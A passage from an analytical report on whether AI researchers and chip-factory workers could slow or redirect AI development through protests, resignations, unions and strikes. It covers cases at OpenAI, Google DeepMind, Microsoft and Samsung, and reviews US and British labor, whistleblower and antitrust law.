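| Endurance | How long can they go without the income or benefits they give up? | The target may only need to wait. |
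| Legal exposure | Could they face dismissal, fines, lawsuits or an order to resume work? | The law can deter a refusal or cut it short. |

Adding up scores on these tests would be misleading, because a strong result on one may not make up for a weak result on another. In the illustration, irreplaceable chip workers would still cause their employer no losses if a court ordered them back to work within 10 days.

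## Could AI researchers slow or redirect a laboratory by refusing to work?

Researchers at frontier laboratories are hard to replace, but very few of them belong to an organization that could use this as leverage. The journalist Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that some can command pay packages worth a billion dollars. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it has not laid anybody off in years. Both writers want researchers to organize, so they have a reason to stress their scarcity. The pay is better evidence, because companies would not offer so much to people they could easily replace.

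This scarcity does not extend to everyone at a large AI company. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites current and former Google employees who think layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened their bargaining power. Both accounts can be right, because Google employs many people and only a small share of them could make Gemini, its main AI model, noticeably better.

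Researchers have much less associational power. Steinhorn cites official US figures showing that 3.7 percent of workers in computer and mathematical occupations are unionized, compared with about 10 percent elsewhere. An article in IPS Journal attributes the gap partly to a culture in which technology workers are well paid, see themselves as professionals and often believe in their company's mission. That belief can also lead them to protest, because people who joined a company to benefit society may feel betrayed when it sells their work to an army.

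### The threat to leave OpenAI

The clearest demonstration of researchers' leverage came in a dispute over who would run OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

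Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to move, so employees could carry out their threat to leave without losing their income. Nearly all of them wanted the same thing, and the board had no way to replace 700 people. Employees also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

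This is weak evidence that researchers could halt AI development. The signers were offering to do the same work for a different employer, and their former chief executive and the company's main investor supported them. Both would probably oppose employees who demanded a slowdown, and competitors would have no commercial reason to hire 700 people who wanted to slow the work down.

### Protests over military contracts

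Google employees won a narrower demand in 2018. Thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to analyze drone footage, and several resigned. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. But the program continued because the data analysis company Palantir took over the work, according to Lovely. Google removed the promise from its website in February 2025.

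One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct and had worked by making controversial projects too costly to continue. Google risked losing engineers it needed because of Maven, so disruption would probably have cost it more than conceding.

Protests over Project Nimbus went much worse for employees. Nimbus is a cloud computing and AI contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. On April 16, 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week, according to the newsletter HR NEWS, and the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid puts the final number at about 50. Google said everyone it fired had taken part in disruption inside its buildings and that the protesters had made colleagues feel threatened. Some of the fired employees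 replied that many of those fired had never entered the offices. They filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labor law, and no outcome has become public.

Google kept the contract. The protesters had disrupted two offices but withheld very little of the work Google depends on, and Google showed that it could do without them.

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. In August, the Guardian and two partner publications had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees had been protesting against the company's Israeli contracts for more than a year. Some had occupied Smith's office in August, and Microsoft had fired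 several of them.

Staff protest explains only part of this decision. Microsoft had kept the contracts through a year of petitions and disruptions, but acted within two months of the news report. Smith credited the reporting, which had found what looked like a breach of Microsoft's terms of service. But the journalists had relied on leaked company documents and sources inside Microsoft, so employees may have had more influence by supplying information than by protesting. The concession was also small, since Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military and the Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

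Early in 2026, about 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. But Google agreed that month to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose."

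Alex Turner, then a researcher at DeepMind, tried persuasion first. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes drafting a proposal for contract terms that Google could defend, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, who then led DeepMind. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but by Turner's account nothing more happened until Google signed, and Turner then resigned.

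A letter puts little pressure on a company unless its managers think the signers might leave or stop working. The 2018 petition had more signatures than either 2026 letter, and some employees did resign. Conceding to employees had also become riskier by 2026. When Anthropic refused similar terms, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, so Google had to consider what else it might lose if it refused.

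### A letter that managers signed too

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 28, 2026 had the most senior signers. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* puts the number of signers at more than 1,200 and describes the statement as a call for a collective slowdown, a stronger demand than the one Fortune reports.

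The signers did not threaten to stop work. They included chief executives and chief scientists, so the statement was closer to a joint appeal from the industry than to a demand by employees on their employers. It may still help anyone who later organizes a refusal. Employees who ask for a slower pace can now cite their own managers, and they have a list of colleagues at other companies who have publicly agreed that a slowdown might be needed.

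### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff are trying to build the organization that the earlier protests lacked. In early May 2026, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind had voted to ask Google to recognize the CWU and a second union, Unite, as the London staff's bargaining representatives. Only CWU members could vote, so the result said little about what other staff thought. Google made a similar point when it said that there had been no vote to unionize. It also said that it valued "constructive dialogue" with employees.

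The organizers want Google to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using its AI. They also want it to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. None of these demands concerns pay, which is unusual for a union.

Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily in a letter on May 19, but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The two sides had 20 working days to negotiate and could extend that period. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).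 The unions applied to the committee in November.

On December 1, Steinhorn reported that a ballot of about 1,200 London employees was approaching. The unions will win recognition if more people vote yes than no. Organizers hope that more than half the staff will vote. At that turnout, they could win with just over 300 votes, or about a quarter of the staff, but a strike with only that much support would leave most of the office at work.

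In another British ballot, in November 2026, staff at the video game company Rockstar Games voted 75.3 percent to 24.7 percent against recognizing a union, on a turnout of 93.2 percent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar's head of publishing interpreted the result as support for dealing with staff directly. Rockstar had fired 31 union members a year earlier, which may have frightened some voters, but the high turnout makes it hard to blame the defeat on apathy.

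Even if the unions won recognition, they might not be able to make DeepMind bargain over military work. A DeepMind spokesperson said in May that the company had declined a request to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday," as quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). According to employees who spoke to Steinhorn, management now argues that a union could negotiate only about matters like these, not about which contracts the company accepts. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* supports this for compulsory bargaining, since it describes recognition as covering pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss military work, but the union would have to persuade or pressure it.

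Google has been more accommodating to another union, Prospect. In November it agreed to let Prospect meet and recruit its UK employees, saying it did so to comply with a new law, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. The agreement covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*.

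### How a research strike would work

Some DeepMind organizers have proposed research strikes if Google refuses their demands. Employees would stop work that they expect to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, but keep making minor updates so that managers do not notice. No such strike has become public.

Secrecy makes sense for the participants. Research is unpredictable, and a manager would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from a failed experiment. Strikers would also keep their salaries, so they could easily keep going. But secrecy also makes the strike hard to use as leverage. Google cannot respond to a loss it has not noticed, and the organizers cannot easily check who is taking part. They would have to announce the strike without naming the strikers, and Google would have to guess whether 20 people or 500 were holding back.

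The effects on Google would also be slow. The current version of Gemini would stay in service, so Google would lose mainly by falling behind its competitors, which could take months to become obvious. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind research engineer who helped with the union drive, thinks the companies are more exposed. She told Steinhorn that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance, and that their makers cannot afford strikes. If she is right, the engineers who keep the servers and software running could cause losses much sooner than the researchers could, which would give the engineers more workplace bargaining power even if they were easier to replace.

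### Leave, or stay and organize?

Liguori resigned in October 2026. She had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, not on weapons, but felt she could not promote AI as a benefit to humanity while Google was, in her words, "complicit in a genocide" in Gaza. Israel rejects the charge of genocide, and Google denies that its technology is being used to harm civilians. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic in September for a different reason, warning that AI could kill all humans.

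Resigning needs no coordination, takes effect immediately, and attracts press attention. Liguori's departure even won a concession. She and Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit, revealed that their contracts banned them from criticizing Google for life. Kirsch says he had raised the clause internally in September without result. After the two went public on October 21, dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, and on October 30 an executive told employees that Google would not enforce it against people who left. Google then removed the lifetime restriction from contracts for new hires, but not from existing ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The concession required little of Google, and the military contracts that led to both resignations did not change.

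The case against resigning is that the people who care most are usually the first to leave, which removes those who might have changed the organization from inside. The economist Albert Hirschman made this point in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). If ten worried researchers leave a laboratory, its leaders may face less opposition to their next decision.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI researchers should organize, though not necessarily through an official union. He writes that US law already gives some protection to two employees who act together over working conditions. He thinks AI researchers hardly need this protection, because a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best people threatened to walk out, whatever the law required. He mentions the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that supports employees interested in organizing.

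Alexander's most original argument is that organized staff could help companies that already want to be careful. Suppose OpenAI plans to build a "looped transformer," which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and may leave less readable reasoning for people to check, and its managers say that Anthropic will build one first if they do not. OpenAI's researchers could ask Anthropic's researchers to refuse as well, and if both groups agreed, neither company would need to worry that the other would build it first. Alexander admits that this might be borderline legal, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead. Organized employees could also make a company's promises more believable, because somebody inside would object if it broke them. One demand he lists is that companies keep their September promises, for instance by hiring independent evaluators by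 a set date.

Alexander also thinks a union would make companies more careful about firing people. He writes that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 after accusing them of leaking information about looped transformer experiments, and that the accusation now seems to be false. His explanation, that OpenAI was angry about the leak and wanted to make an example of somebody, is a guess. The post includes the company's accusation but no response from OpenAI to his account, so this is best treated as one side of a dispute.

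Researchers can combine organizing with leaving or threatening to leave. Liguori stayed for a year to organize before she resigned, and has since said that DeepMind's staff should have gone on strike in 2026. Alexander recommends that people who are ready to quit first consider threatening to quit unless they get what they want. Such a threat is much more powerful if 50 people make it together, which takes the kind of organizing he proposes.

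### Would a rival simply carry on?

A refusal at a single company may not stop the work, because another company can take it over, as Palantir did with Maven. In 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for classified contracts, while OpenAI, xAI, Google and others accepted similar terms.

If a company withdraws from building a weapon and a competitor takes over, employees who only wanted to avoid helping have succeeded, but those who wanted nobody to build it have achieved little. Lovely reasonably replies that employees at the other companies have leverage too, and that one success can set an example for them. But the success of Google's employees in 2018 did not lead Palantir's employees to stop the same project.

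A simple calculation shows what a strike at one laboratory could do to the pace of the whole field. Suppose that the leading laboratory is four months ahead of the next, and that a strike stops its progress completely while its rivals carry on as before. Then:

Delay to the field = the length of the strike or the leader's lead, whichever is shorter

Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading laboratory is four months ahead of the second and seven months ahead of the third. A three-month strike at the leader would delay the next major advance by three months, but an eight-month strike would delay it by only four, because the second laboratory would get there first. A strike at the second laboratory alone would cause no delay. If employees at both struck for eight months, the delay would be seven months, because the third laboratory would then make the advance. These assumptions are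 crude, since rivals might hire the strikers and speed up, or slow down because they faced less competition. But the calculation suggests that, for researchers who want to slow the field, organizing at more of the leading companies matters more than holding out longer at one.

### Shares, loyalty and disagreement

Employees who own shares in a laboratory lose money if a refusal to work damages it. In 2023, OpenAI employees had a financial reason to act together because the board's decision had threatened the value of their shares. A demand to slow down would give them a financial reason not to. Some people will accept the loss, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic before his shares vested, according to NDTV, but a strike needs hundreds of people to do so.

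Companies can also use pay to win over their most important employees. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, partly because they worried about what Google would do with their inventions. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Alexander's dozen irreplaceable researchers would have great leverage, but they would also be cheap to buy off compared with a whole workforce.

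Loyalty to a company's mission may be a greater obstacle than money at some laboratories. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at Anthropic are "Dario-pilled," meaning devoted to Amodei and his mission, though some are becoming interested in organizing. This is the opinion of someone at a competing company. But researchers at any laboratory who think their own company is the most careful one have a reason to fear that a strike would help a less careful competitor.

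Researchers also disagree about what to demand. Liguori told The Intercept that many DeepMind colleagues accept military work because they think the West must defend itself against Russia and China. She sees much broader support for ruling out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Another DeepMind employee believes researchers in the United States care more about AI's threat to human survival than about military contracts. Liguori thinks talk of "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. A union might therefore lose many of the people it would need for a strike if it demanded an end to all military work, or some of its most committed organizers if it asked only for limits on autonomous weapons.

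Alexander suggests that researchers begin with the question of whether AI systems will take over their own jobs, since it affects all of them. Colleagues who disagree about Gaza or human extinction may still want a say in this, and US labor law is more likely to protect them when they ask for it because the question concerns working conditions. But Lovely doubts that employees could persuade a laboratory to give up automating research, because that is what its leaders want most. He thinks they have a better chance of stopping a Pentagon contract.

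## What does the law let technology workers refuse?

If researchers at a frontier laboratory refuse to train a model because they think it is unsafe, their refusal raises three separate legal questions. Is the refusal lawful, or could a court forbid it or award damages? Can the company dismiss them for it? Does the company have to bargain over what they want? The answers can differ. For example, an American employee who stops work to protest against a foreign war usually breaks no law, but the company can usually fire her and does not have to negotiate about the war.

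### Acting together under American law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is the main US law on unions and strikes in private companies. It gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection," even if they have no union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity. *The Right to Strike*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, cites a 1962 Supreme Court case about workers without a union who walked out because their workplace was too cold. The Court ruled that their employer had no right to fire them.

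An unsafe model, unlike a cold workshop, might mostly harm people other than the workers, so the researchers have to show that it affects them as employees. The leading case is *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), about a newsletter that, among other things, criticized a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The U.S. Supreme Court held that employees keep their protection when they try to improve their lot through channels outside their own workplace. The company's workers already earned more than the vetoed minimum, but according to the text of the opinion on FindLaw, a minimum wage influences wages far above it.

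Sometimes the link to employment is too weak. Meisburg's *Guideline Memorandum Concerning Unfair Labor Practice Charges Involving Political Advocacy* (2008) explained how the Board's lawyers would judge such cases. According to McGrath North's *NLRB Issues Guideline on Unfair Labor Practice Charges Involving Political Advocacy*, they would look for a direct connection between the issue and a specific employment concern. Nurses who had complained to state agencies about the quality of patient care lacked that connection. Researchers who say only that a model endangers the public are in much the same position.

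A demand for more safety staff is easier to defend because a short-handed team works longer hours under more pressure. Gaskins (2026) similarly argues in *Sustainability Meets Solidarity* that employees can present climate change as a workplace issue. But Scott Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that researchers probably could not claim protection by arguing that the destruction of the world would worsen their working conditions, since it would damage everything else just as much.

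The 2008 memorandum was also stricter about strikes over political matters that the employer does not control. In *Can Bumper Sticker Get You Bumped*, Littler, a law firm that represents employers, found only "marginal support in case law" for this rule. The rule should be less of a problem for AI researchers than for people striking over immigration law, because a laboratory controls which models it trains.

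A separate rule covers people who stop work because of abnormally dangerous conditions. The walkout may be lawful even if a union contract bans strikes. The NLRB's guide gives the example of broken ventilation in a spray-painting shop. Duff's *Labor Viscerality?* distinguishes this rule from the general protection for employees who stop work in good faith over health and safety dangers. But the statute refers to danger "at the place of employment," so it fits a workplace hazard like paint fumes better than a model that might harm strangers after its release.

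Legal rights may also be hard to enforce. LeClercq (2025) argues in *Labor Strife and Peace* that protection for protests by nonunion workers has gradually eroded, giving employers opportunities to fire agitators. In early 2026, the National Labor Relations Board dropped charges against SpaceX after concluding that it lacked jurisdiction, according to OnLabor. SpaceX now develops AI models too, and it is unclear whether its AI researchers could turn to the Board.

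### Who can strike, and how

The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct others for the employer. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managers who shape company policy. Job titles don't determine who is excluded, so a "research lead" with no authority over colleagues may still have protection. But many of a laboratory's most valuable researchers run teams, so the people with the most marketplace bargaining power may have the least legal protection.

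Protection also depends on the form of the refusal. The Board and the courts have long denied protection to partial strikes, in which employees refuse some tasks but continue to be paid for the rest. Researchers who refused only to work on a dangerous training run could therefore lose protection they might have kept by stopping work entirely. The secret research strikes proposed at DeepMind would have the same problem in the United States. According to the NLRB's guide, the Act also does not protect sit-down strikes or, under the Board's rulings, "a plan to strike, return to work, and strike again."

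Strikers must also take reasonable precautions against imminent damage to the employer's property. For example, engineers in charge of a training run could save its progress and hand over control before leaving.

If researchers strike for better conditions, the company cannot fire them, but it can hire permanent replacements, and the strikers may have to wait for a vacancy before they can return. But if they strike over the company's breach of labor law, such as firing somebody for organizing, the company must give them their jobs back, even if it has to dismiss the replacements.

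Courts have not settled whether a company may permanently automate strikers' jobs. Gantt argues in *Automation as Retaliation* that an employer that does so should have to prove it had legitimate business reasons and was not punishing the strikers. Courts have accepted that a striker's job may disappear for economic reasons, so a laboratory could argue that its newest model does the work more cheaply.

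### Other companies and the duty to bargain

American law bans unions from secondary boycotts, which put pressure on one company in order to hurt another. The example in the NLRB's guide is a strike to make one employer stop doing business with a second. In 1980, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo because of the invasion of Afghanistan. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that this was an unlawful secondary boycott despite its political motive. A union that went on strike to make a laboratory drop a military customer would risk the same ruling, although it could argue that the dispute was about its members' own work.

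The Act defines a labor organization broadly enough to include an informal employee council that deals with management over working conditions, so avoiding the word "union" would not help much.

Another case from the same boycott went better for the dockworkers. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982), the Court refused to let an employer obtain an injunction against the stoppage. It relied on the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which bars federal courts from issuing injunctions in most peaceful labor disputes. *Death of Labor Law* (Velazquez, 2025) argues that this restriction would still help workers if the Supreme Court dismantled the rest of federal labor law. Together, the dockworkers' cases show that a court may be unable to stop a refusal to work but still make the union pay damages for it.

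A company has to bargain only if a union represents a majority of a defined group of its employees, and then only over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. A union may raise other subjects but may not refuse to sign a contract over them. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a cleaning company did not have to bargain over its decision to end an unprofitable contract, but had to discuss the effects on the workers who lost their jobs. By the same reasoning, a laboratory would not have to negotiate over whether to develop AI, although it would have to negotiate over severance pay if it decided to halt.

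### British strike law

Workers who strike in Great Britain usually break their employment contracts. Their union would be liable for encouraging them to do so, but the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 gives it immunity in a trade dispute. The Act defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that is wholly or mainly about subjects such as terms and conditions, discipline, or the allocation of work.

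British courts have sometimes interpreted "terms and conditions" of employment generously. In *P v NASUWT* (2003), teachers refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom their school had been told to take back. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that this was a dispute about terms and conditions. Researchers who refuse to train a particular model could make the same argument.

*BBC v Hearn* (1977) is less encouraging. A union planned to block the broadcast of a football final to South Africa in protest against apartheid, and the Court of Appeal found no trade dispute. One of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested there might have been one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. In a 1982 shipping case, *Universe Tankships*, Lord Cross rejected the idea that a union could turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute by demanding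 a contract term. DeepMind staff's demand for a right to refuse projects could lead to an argument over these two opinions.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made strikes easier to organize but did not widen the list of subjects workers can lawfully strike over or restore the right to strike in support of workers at another company. In July 2026 the union leader Gawain Little was still calling for both changes, according to the Morning Star's *Employment Rights Act does not go far enough, Miners' Gala hears* (2026). The table shows what the Act has changed and draws mainly on Eversheds Sutherland's *The UK Employment Rights Act* (2026), with the start date for electronic voting taken from Mondaq's *August's Changes To Statutory Balloting* (2026) and the rule on dismissal from the government guidance *Trade union requirements*.

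| Subject | Old rule | New rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout in a strike ballot | At least 50% of members entitled to vote | No minimum | Not yet in force; no date set |
| Notice to the employer | 14 days | 10 days | February 18, 2026 |
| How long a vote authorizes action | 6 months | 12 months | February 18, 2026 |
| Protection from dismissal during lawful action | 12 weeks | Whole length of the action | February 18, 2026 |
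| Voting method | Post | Post, electronic or workplace voting | August 25, 2026 |
| Protection from lesser penalties for striking | None specific to strikes | Protection from detriment | October 30, 2026 |
| Votes needed for union recognition | A majority of voters who also make up 40% of the whole group | A majority of voters | April 2026 |

Parliament has voted to repeal the 50% turnout rule for strike ballots, but the repeal has not taken effect. Slaughter and May's *From roadmap to reality* explains that the government must first consider how electronic and workplace voting affect participation. Mahmood's *Union leaders urge business secretary to scrap 50% turnout rule* (December 4, 2026) reported that union leaders were still pressing for the repeal and that the government had repeated its promise to carry it out after this assessment. A union that balloted 400 members at a laboratory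 would therefore still need at least 200 to vote, and more than half of those voting to support a strike.

Union members can also vote for action short of a strike, such as refusing particular tasks. An open research strike could therefore be protected in Britain, though it would not be in the United States, and the employer could still withhold pay. The union has to give the employer 10 days' notice, so a secret research strike could not be protected.

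The new recognition rule may matter more at DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of people who could vote at about 1,000, and Steinhorn puts it at 1,200. Under the old rule, the unions would have needed 400 to 480 yes votes, however few people took part.

An employer can agree to bargain over more than the default subjects of pay, hours and holidays. Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) lists others, such as the allocation of work, discipline and physical working conditions. But most collective agreements in Britain are "binding in honour only." If Google agreed to an ethics clause and then ignored it, the union would usually have to rely on industrial action, unless the clause had become part of individual employment contracts.

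Nobody has brought a case about an unsafe AI model, so the predictions in the next table are based on cases in other industries. The American columns apply to employees who are not supervisors or managers and who stop work completely.

| Researchers' demand | US: protection from dismissal | US: duty to bargain with a majority union | Great Britain: trade dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More safety staff | Likely, if they link it to workload | Likely over workload, less certain over the size of the team | Likely |
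| A right for each person to decline the work | Likely, since it concerns duties and discipline | Likely | Arguable either way |
| Limits on automating their own jobs | Likely | Over the effects on staff, and perhaps over the decision | Likely |
| An outside safety test before release | Doubtful | Probably not | Doubtful |
| A halt in development | Unlikely | Only over the effects on staff | Unlikely |

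### Contracts, shares and visas

A researcher with good legal protection may still have signed a contract that makes refusing expensive. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and those who declined risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI stopped after the press reported the practice. The US National Labor Relations Board had ruled in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that employers may not offer departing employees severance agreements with such broad restrictions. That ruling does not cover supervisors, and a later Board could reverse it. In Britain, a contract cannot prevent workers from making disclosures that whistleblowing law protects, but it may restrict other criticism.

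A strike could also delay or forfeit shares that an employee has not yet earned. Suppose a company grants a researcher shares worth $4 million, a quarter of them for each year of work. If a three-month strike only delayed the schedule, it would postpone $250,000 worth of shares. If she lost her job after the first year, she would lose the remaining $3 million. American employers may not punish strikers by canceling benefits the strikers have already earned, but they generally don't have to pay for time not worked.

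For researchers on work visas, dismissal can also mean leaving the country. A worker on an H-1B, the usual US visa for specialists, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. US immigration rules do not treat striking as a violation of that visa, and British rules make a similar allowance for lawful industrial action. But strikers are still at risk if they lose their jobs, for instance because the strike turns out to be unprotected. Junior researchers may find it harder than well-known ones to get another sponsor in time.

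### Whistleblowing

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report a danger, not people who refuse to work on it. The US has no federal law written for AI employees. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would ban retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. The bill had not become law by July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it might not cover outside evaluators or employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

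California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Employees in other jobs must rely on more general laws.

SB 53 may also help some people who refuse to work. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and an older California law bans retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. A researcher could rely on both laws to decline to join a training run that violated the company's own framework. This would be risky, because the older law would protect the researcher only if the run were actually illegal, and an honest belief that it was would not be enough.

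Britain has no whistleblower law specific to AI, but its general law protects workers who reasonably believe they are disclosing a danger to health or safety in the public interest. A separate rule protects employees who take appropriate steps to shield themselves "or other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the rule could cover danger to the public. An engineer who refused to connect an out-of-control system to the internet would have a similar argument. Someone who refused to start a six-month training run would find it harder to show the danger was imminent.

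These laws usually help only after the company has retaliated. Alexander warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, and that people who complain internally before going public are easy to identify.

### Could unions at rival laboratories agree to slow down?

Alexander claims that unions at different laboratories could agree on a slowdown with less antitrust scrutiny than the companies would face. He is right that antitrust law is a problem for the companies. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a concern for safety does not excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. The US government also sued the major car makers in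 1969 for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls. An agreement to delay a dangerous AI model would have a far better purpose, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to hold back a product.

Antitrust law has an exemption for workers. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a union's actions in a labor dispute do not violate antitrust law as long as the union acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labor groups. In Alexander's example, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic agree to refuse to build looped transformers. They would have a good claim to the exemption if their dispute concerned their jobs, for instance because the design would make their monitoring work much harder. If they objected only to the danger to the public, a court might decide that this was not a labor dispute.

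The claim is much weaker if managers take part. The electricians' union in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945) lost its exemption because it had worked with employers to keep competitors' equipment out of New York City. Under *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a union also cannot agree with one group of employers to impose terms on their rivals. OpenAI therefore could not safely promise its union a slowdown on the condition that Anthropic's union got the same promise. One of Alexander's own doubts about his example is that it might look like "a nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives.

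He also suggests that formally recognized unions could bring both companies to the bargaining table. *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996) protects employers that act together as part of collective bargaining, but the case concerned pay, which the employers had to bargain over, so it would be a weak basis for an agreement to stop building a kind of model.

Even a valid exemption would protect the researchers only from antitrust claims, and their companies might still be free to fire them. The agreement would also be hard to extend to London, where a union at DeepMind might call a strike over DeepMind's own models but could not lawfully call one to support researchers at Anthropic.

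## Could chip-factory workers interrupt the supply of AI chips?

The managers of a chip factory would notice a strike within one shift, whereas Google might take months to notice a research strike at DeepMind. On April 23, 2026, workers at Samsung Electronics, the South Korean company that makes about a third of the world's computer memory, rallied for higher bonuses. *Samsung workers rally, call for larger share of AI profits* (Turki, 2026) puts the crowd at about 40,000. That night, the number of wafers moving through Samsung's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, fell by about 58 percent, and the number moving through its memory business fell by about 18 percent, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026). These are Korean press reports of internal figures for a single night, so they are only a rough guide to what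 a longer strike would do.

The workers had planned an 18-day strike for May but called it off hours before it was due to start. The dispute is the best evidence so far of how much leverage chip workers have.

### Why a stoppage does so much damage

Samsung's Korean chip factories run 24 hours a day in three shifts. If a line stops abruptly, temperature and pressure changes inside the machines can ruin wafers worth hundreds of billions of won (100 billion won is about $66 million). After an 18-day strike, restarting and stabilizing the line could take another two or three weeks, so Samsung could lose about five weeks of normal production.

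Customers would struggle to replace lost Samsung output with chips from SK Hynix or Micron, its only competitors in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung had already sold all the HBM4, the newest generation, that it would make in 2026. Approving a new supplier can also take a long time. *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Samsung struggled to get its previous generation of HBM through Nvidia's tests for much of 2025.

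Slow testing makes the workers' output hard to replace. It also increases what Samsung could lose from a strike, because a customer that has spent months approving a competitor's memory may not come back when the strike ends. Workers who want to keep their jobs have some reason to worry about this too.

### What keeps the chips coming

Much of a modern chip factory is automated, so it can run for a while with fewer people. Strikers would need to coordinate across sites, shifts and jobs to shut it down, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026). Managers and non-union workers can also keep some machines running. But the machines still need maintenance, and an engineer quoted in the Korean press warned that poor equipment management alone could cut memory output by 10 to 20 percent.

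Customers can draw on stocks for a while if production stops. In May 2026, world stocks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones, covered about four to six weeks of demand. Samsung also had plenty of warning. On May 14, a week before the strike was due to start, it began a "warm-down," putting fewer new wafers into production and stabilizing its equipment so that a stoppage would ruin fewer of them. It gave priority to high-bandwidth memory, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026). On some lines Samsung reportedly cut the intake of new wafers by about 30 percent, so the threat of a strike was already reducing production.

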